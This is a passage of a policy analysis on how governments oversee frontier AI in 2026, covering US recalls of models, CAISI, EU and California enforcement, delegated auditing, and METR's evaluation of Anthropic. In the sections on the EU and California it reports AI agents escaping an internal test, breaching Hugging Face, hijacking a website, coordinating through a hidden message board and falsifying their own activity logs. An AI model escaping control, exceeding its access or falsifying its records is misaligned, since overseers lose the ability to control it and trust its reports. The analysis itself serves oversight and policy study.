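Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the wider release, but it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". Altman said he disliked the idea of the government choosing a company's customers.

Because this was a request, OpenAI had no order to appeal and no stated standard to meet. It could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to Transformer, CAISI again played only a small part. The administration later approved the release.

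Releasing a model that is good at hacking to vetted partners first is sensible because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before wider release. Anthropic had done the same with Mythos on its own initiative. The weakness was in how the government chose the partners. It published no criteria, and a hospital left off the list had nobody obvious to ask.

The White House's quarrel with Anthropic was probably not its only reason for acting against the company, because the quarrel gave it no reason to hold back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well. Officials seem to have been worried about what the models could do. The quarrel could still explain why Anthropic received a legal order on a Friday evening and OpenAI received a request.

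### Fast action or no settled process?

The events of June 2026 can be read as evidence that a government can act quickly against a frontier model when it wants to, contrary to the view that governments are always too slow for AI. The administration had no AI statute, yet it took two leading models offline within hours and got new promises from their developer, Anthropic, within three weeks. The decision was easy to reverse, as Collingridge advised, because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls and could switch them off and later back on.

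The other reading is that the government acted without a settled process. No law specified which dangers justify removing a model. Officials did not give the company their evidence in writing, the government's own testers had little part in the process, and the president was listening to outsiders with business interests. The decision about the same model might have been different if different people had been on the phone.

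Both readings are accurate, but the second matters more for judging whether the government is equipped to regulate. A fast decision is valuable only if it is right, and nobody outside the government can tell whether this one was. A wrongful recall deprives hospitals and banks of a tool for repairing their software, and even a correct recall, if reached by luck, is no reason to expect the next one to be correct.

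Prompt review can keep a fast decision from being arbitrary. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline has 48 hours to ask a separate board to review whether there was an emergency, and the board has five days to rule. On that schedule, Anthropic could have had a ruling by June 19. A similar procedure for AI would need a board with security clearances and technical staff, but it would not have to delay the first order.

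Companies may also share less with governments. The US government took part in testing Fable before launch and then restricted it anyway. Anthropic has no public evidence that officials misused anything from those tests. But a developer deciding whether to offer its next model under the voluntary order will weigh the chance that early access leads to a ban it cannot appeal.

The two interventions show that the US government has more power over frontier models than its lack of an AI statute suggests. They provide much less evidence about how well an agency would use that power under clear rules, and they can't settle what governments in general can do. The same administration made both within a few weeks, while it was fighting one of the companies in court and arguing internally about whether to regulate at all. Another administration might have listened to CAISI, or might have hesitated until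 the dangerous model had spread.

### CAISI after June

In May, the administration removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June, it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI had published assessments of Chinese models, including ones from Z.ai and DeepSeek. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

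CAISI has good reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed report on a jailbreak would help people use it. But it could publish its testing methods and general conclusions, as AISI does. If it publishes nothing, customers cannot use its results to choose a careful developer, and outside scientists cannot find its mistakes the way Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip.

In July, the White House started Gold Eagle, a program that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, much like the clearinghouse in the June order. The named participants included the Commerce and Homeland Security departments but, again, not CAISI, NDTV reports. Gold Eagle could improve the government's response to incidents, but leaving out CAISI would make it harder to connect a new flaw with the models that can exploit it.

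On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and Wiles. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The group's main job is to keep the United States ahead in AI, but it is also supposed to protect Americans' interests and consult consumer groups, religious organizations and companies.

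The Force might settle who is in charge, which was still unsettled in June. Because an intelligence chief leads it and a senior Pentagon official is a member, it might also get secret information to the people who need it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that the administration is presenting model safety as a security matter for officials to decide in secret, and so neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The announcement did not explain how the Force would decide whether a model is safe enough to sell.

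By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

A testing body can be close to political leaders and still do its job. AISI also has close ties to the prime minister, but it publishes much of its research. CAISI has stopped releasing reports, so outsiders would have almost no way to notice if the White House changed a finding. CAISI also has no legal protection, so its staff would have little to rely on if they objected.

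### The EU AI Office's first four months

The European Union had the legal process that the US government lacked in June, but it has moved much more slowly. On July 31, two days before its new powers began, the Commission announced that the AI Office would get 38 more people to monitor companies. The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that investigators can interview companies' staff and that technology workers can report violations through a confidential online tool.

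*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and campaign groups wanted the office to be tougher. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored companies' safety frameworks, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office questioned the makers of advanced models about safety. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks, which suggests it was at least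 keeping track of who had ignored it.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This early notice was a success, although the office could not yet punish companies for staying silent. It did not last, and in November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, admitted that the office had learned of some incidents from the press. She said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

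Virkkunen also said the office had sent both companies specific questions on November 6, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. That was 108 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission first asked about the incidents in October, which would make the delay somewhat shorter.

#### Does the law cover models in testing?

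The delay may be partly due to legal uncertainty. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies have put on the European market, and it exempts some research. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers such cases.

A Commission official said that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this broad interpretation to lead to the first legal fights. Oddly, it means a company could run a reckless test without breaking the rules, provided the model did not escape.

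The office may have a stronger argument. Companies that sell advanced models in Europe have to assess and reduce serious risks, and a dangerous internal test could show that they had done this badly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites sources on the Commission's plans who mentioned this approach and expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

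#### Slow or careful?

Four months after gaining its powers, the office had not announced a fine, a corrective order or an evaluation of any model. Its expert panel, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, can help with evaluations, and Virkkunen called a meeting of the panel in October. But asking for documents takes fewer resources than testing a model and is less likely to start a dispute with Washington. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

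EU cases against technology companies usually take a long time. The Commission opened proceedings against X under its social media law in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. If an AI case took as long, the models involved would be obsolete before it ended. The EU can demand corrections and restrict a model before a case is finished, but it has yet to show that it can do so quickly. Still, in an EU case Anthropic and OpenAI know which law applies to them, can answer in writing, and can challenge a fine in court, none of which Anthropic could do on June 12.

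### California's first year with SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and California had not announced any penalty under it by early December. The law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials could learn from these summaries about a dangerous model before its release, but the public cannot judge the summaries' quality. Annual statistics on incidents, without company names, begin in 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025).

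SB 53 failed its first prominent test. At a hearing on August 10, a senior official from the emergency office said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Mission Local reports that the law also missed the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a separate May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

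State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, says SB 1047 would have covered the breach. It might have, because it required companies to report a model acting on its own. But that applied only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed. The stronger argument for SB 1047 is that it required yearly outside audits, which might have caught weak controls before the agents escaped. Governor Newsom's office replied that the legislature had designed SB 53 to be updated.

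*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, defends the law's basic approach, which is to trust companies to design their own precautions and publish evidence about them, and then have the government check what they say. This produces information that legislators need to write better rules. The report also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The events of the summer showed why, because officials cannot check a company's account of an incident that the company never had to report.

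California Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed two AI safety bills and ordered research into a "kill switch" for agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on November 18 the state recommended tougher legislation, including security standards and emergency plans. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has also called for a stronger SB 53.

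California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach without waiting for a new law, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to California laws in general and does not mention SB 53. Older laws on computer crime or consumer protection may therefore matter more than SB 53, which was written for frontier AI.

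The subpoena could also answer questions that a voluntary investigation left open. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the breach. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and that some had falsified parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the warnings. Bonta can demand the documents that show what OpenAI knew in May and what it did next.

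## Delegated oversight and the proposals to use it for AI

When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided what they could examine. Under delegated oversight, private experts would still do the checking, but a public authority would supervise them and could require companies to give them the access they need. This would let a government with few experts of its own rely on outside ones.

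Two American regulators come up most often as models for AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says Amodei wants an FAA for AI and Demis Hassabis wants a FINRA for AI. Amodei had in mind the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft, but the FAA has long left much of the checking to the manufacturers.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies its design. Under a program the FAA adopted in 2005, a large manufacturer can set up a unit of its own employees who approve designs and test results on the agency's behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, whom Boeing selected and paid. About 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

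This saves the government money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than officials did.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.

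The House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, found that at least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA had also failed to tell the agency about a 2012 simulator test they knew of. In it, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the respondents who represented the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

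Official inquiries reached different conclusions about whether delegation itself was at fault. A review by ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded that the FAA had too little involvement in MCAS to judge Boeing's assumptions about it. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary found the delegation system sound and recommended improving it. These conclusions are compatible, because an FAA with more staff and better information could have delegated routine work and reviewed MCAS itself.

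The FAA also made a serious mistake that had little to do with delegation. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work or stop them from talking to the agency. Before delegating work on critical systems, the FAA must also review certain assumptions about how pilots will react. A similar rule for AI would let private evaluators run established tests but keep officials involved whenever a model showed an ability nobody had seen before.

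### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) adds that FINRA watches trading for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA can demand a member's records, question its staff, and fine or expel the firm, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

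The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. Brokers fund FINRA through fees on their revenue, trades and staff registrations. The fees support about 4,000 employees, whom FINRA can pay outside civil service scales.

Critics have long argued that FINRA is too lenient with its members. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford between 2003 and 2005, years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed. The SEC had missed the fraud too, so government staff would not necessarily have done better. Small brokers have the opposite complaint, that the rules cost them too much, as capture theory would predict if large firms shaped the rules.

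Others object that a private body should not have so much public power. FINRA, for example, does not have to answer freedom of information requests. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI body with the power to block a model would invite the same challenge, so a government agency would almost certainly have to confirm its decisions.

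FINRA's funding model would be easy to copy. A levy of $100 million a year, split equally among five AI developers, would cost OpenAI about 0.15 percent of its 2025 revenue. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few matter much to its budget. An AI regulator with only five members would get a fifth of its money from each. Unless the law made payment compulsory, any of them could threaten to withhold its share.

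### Three plans for AI

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Hassabis proposed a standards body in July, and Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. They differ most in who chooses the checker and who can stop a release:

| | Hassabis's standards body | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the checker? | The body tests models itself | The developer, from organizations CAISI has licensed | The developer, from evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
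| Who pays? | The industry | The developer | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| What access does it get? | Models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first | Records, staff and systems | Continuing access to company information |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody at first | Not the auditor, though violations can bring fines | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

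#### An industry body without a government

Hassabis argues in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with the full range of human mental abilities is probably only a few years away. He wanted a standards body staffed by independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and overseen by the government, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped it could start work by the end of the year.

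The administration was interested at first. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised Trump against the idea, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first.

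By September the three companies were planning to go ahead alone. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* describes a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would set rules for testing and incident reports, and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor. Its planners disagreed about whether it should also test models, because some thought CAISI lacked the resources to test them thoroughly.

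Without government backing, this AI authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business, but Meta could ignore the AI authority and keep releasing models. SEC supervision also gives FINRA considerable protection from antitrust suits, which a group of AI companies acting without government supervision would not have. Still, if the companies agreed on a format for reporting incidents, a later law could make it compulsory.

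#### Licensed auditors

The Great American AI Act draft would require large frontier developers to hire at least one independent verification organization. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, according to Roll Call, these organizations would check whether a developer was obeying the law and had an adequate safety framework, then send the results to CAISI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organizations can adapt faster than a federal regulator.

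Licensing would let CAISI punish careless auditors, but developers would still choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. CAISI could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself. The draft would also protect auditors from some lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. This protection might persuade cautious firms to take on audits, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

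Transformer notes that a developer would not have to follow its auditor's recommendations. But it could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the law's own requirements. Over a year, one continuing violation could cost $365 million, close to the EU's maximum for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A week-long violation would cost at most $7 million, less than the extra revenue from launching early in the example above.

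The auditors would also face the shortage of reliable tests that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises as an objection to OpenAI's plan for federal rules.

The draft has little chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state laws. In July, its sponsors introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with much stronger powers to write rules and an emergency power to shut down a model.

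#### Anthropic's bill

Under Anthropic's bill, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the bill would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

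Critics quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* objected to several parts of it:

- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the government would not license the evaluators. He expected them to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the standard for stopping a model was absurdly high. Officials would have to show that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He thought courts could block a model more easily under existing law.
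- Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, noted that Anthropic's June framework had opposed overriding state law without strong federal rules, and said the bill was weaker than that framework.

Bullock was more favorable than the others. He called the bill reasonable and liked its provisions for continuing audits and access to information. He also understood why someone who distrusted the president might limit the power to shut down models.

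Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his promise to revise the section on state law. States would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure companies can shut down their models. Cimino said the aim was to let a court block a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, based on an independent evaluator's assessment.

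Cimino's description is much broader than the leaked text. Suppose a model lets novices break into hospital networks four times as often, but nobody knows of a gang planning to use it. That ability is dangerous, but a judge might find no imminent threat to more than 50 people. Anthropic has reason to fear arbitrary orders after what happened to it in June, but a judge's involvement already guards against them. Judges can hear emergency requests within days, so the main obstacle would be how much the government had to prove. A lower standard of proof, with a judge still deciding, would address both Anthropic's concern and Calvin's.

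### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outside evaluators can do when a company voluntarily grants them deep access. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on interviews, training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to use those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

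Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Based on one index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other plausible assumptions about how difficult the tasks were. The team also relied on other evidence, but readers cannot judge how well it supports the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

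METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers where the redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defense that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that this concern is reasonable, but a regulator could still read the evidence in confidence.

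Access was still valuable because it let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In August the public report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave an estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which nobody could have established from the public report alone.

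METR takes donations and accepts no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chose its evaluator and could decline to invite METR back.

In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons,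 has less access and needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. A law could make all of this compulsory for every developer and let the government, rather than the company, settle disputes over redactions.

### What a government would still have to do

Even with excellent private evaluators, a government would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. METR can estimate how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, but it has no authority to set a limit. Officials would also have to decide whether to stop a release and then defend that decision in court.

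Governments would need staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. An agency that only files evaluators' reports would be in the same position as the FAA engineers who did not know how MCAS had changed. The agency should license evaluators, preferably assign them to companies, and re-run some of their tests without warning. It would need the right to see unredacted evidence and to talk to evaluators without the company present. Government staff would also have to handle tests that depend on secret information about weapons, and coordinate the response when an attack hit several companies or hospitals at once.

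This could take surprisingly few people. The figures below are rough guesses for an agency overseeing seven developers:

| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Licensing, assigning and disciplining evaluators | 8 |
| Following each developer closely, with three people per company | 21 |
| Re-running tests and doing secret ones | 20 |
| Handling incidents, with two people on duty at all times | 10 |
| Setting standards, deciding on releases and going to court | 15 |
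| Total | 74 |

At $300,000 a person, including overheads, the agency would cost about $22 million a year, excluding computing power. That is roughly twice what Congress gives CAISI, and the agency would need nearly twice CAISI's estimated staff. If every guess is half the true figure, it would need about 150 people, still only slightly more than the NRC has for each reactor operator.

Delegation would not reduce the government's headcount by much at this scale. If each of seven developers hosted six evaluators, as Anthropic does, there would be 42 evaluators, fewer than the number of officials supervising them. Delegation would mainly help with hiring, since private evaluators can recruit without civil service pay scales or federal hiring delays. The government would still have to recruit the 20 testers itself, and they would be the hardest to find.
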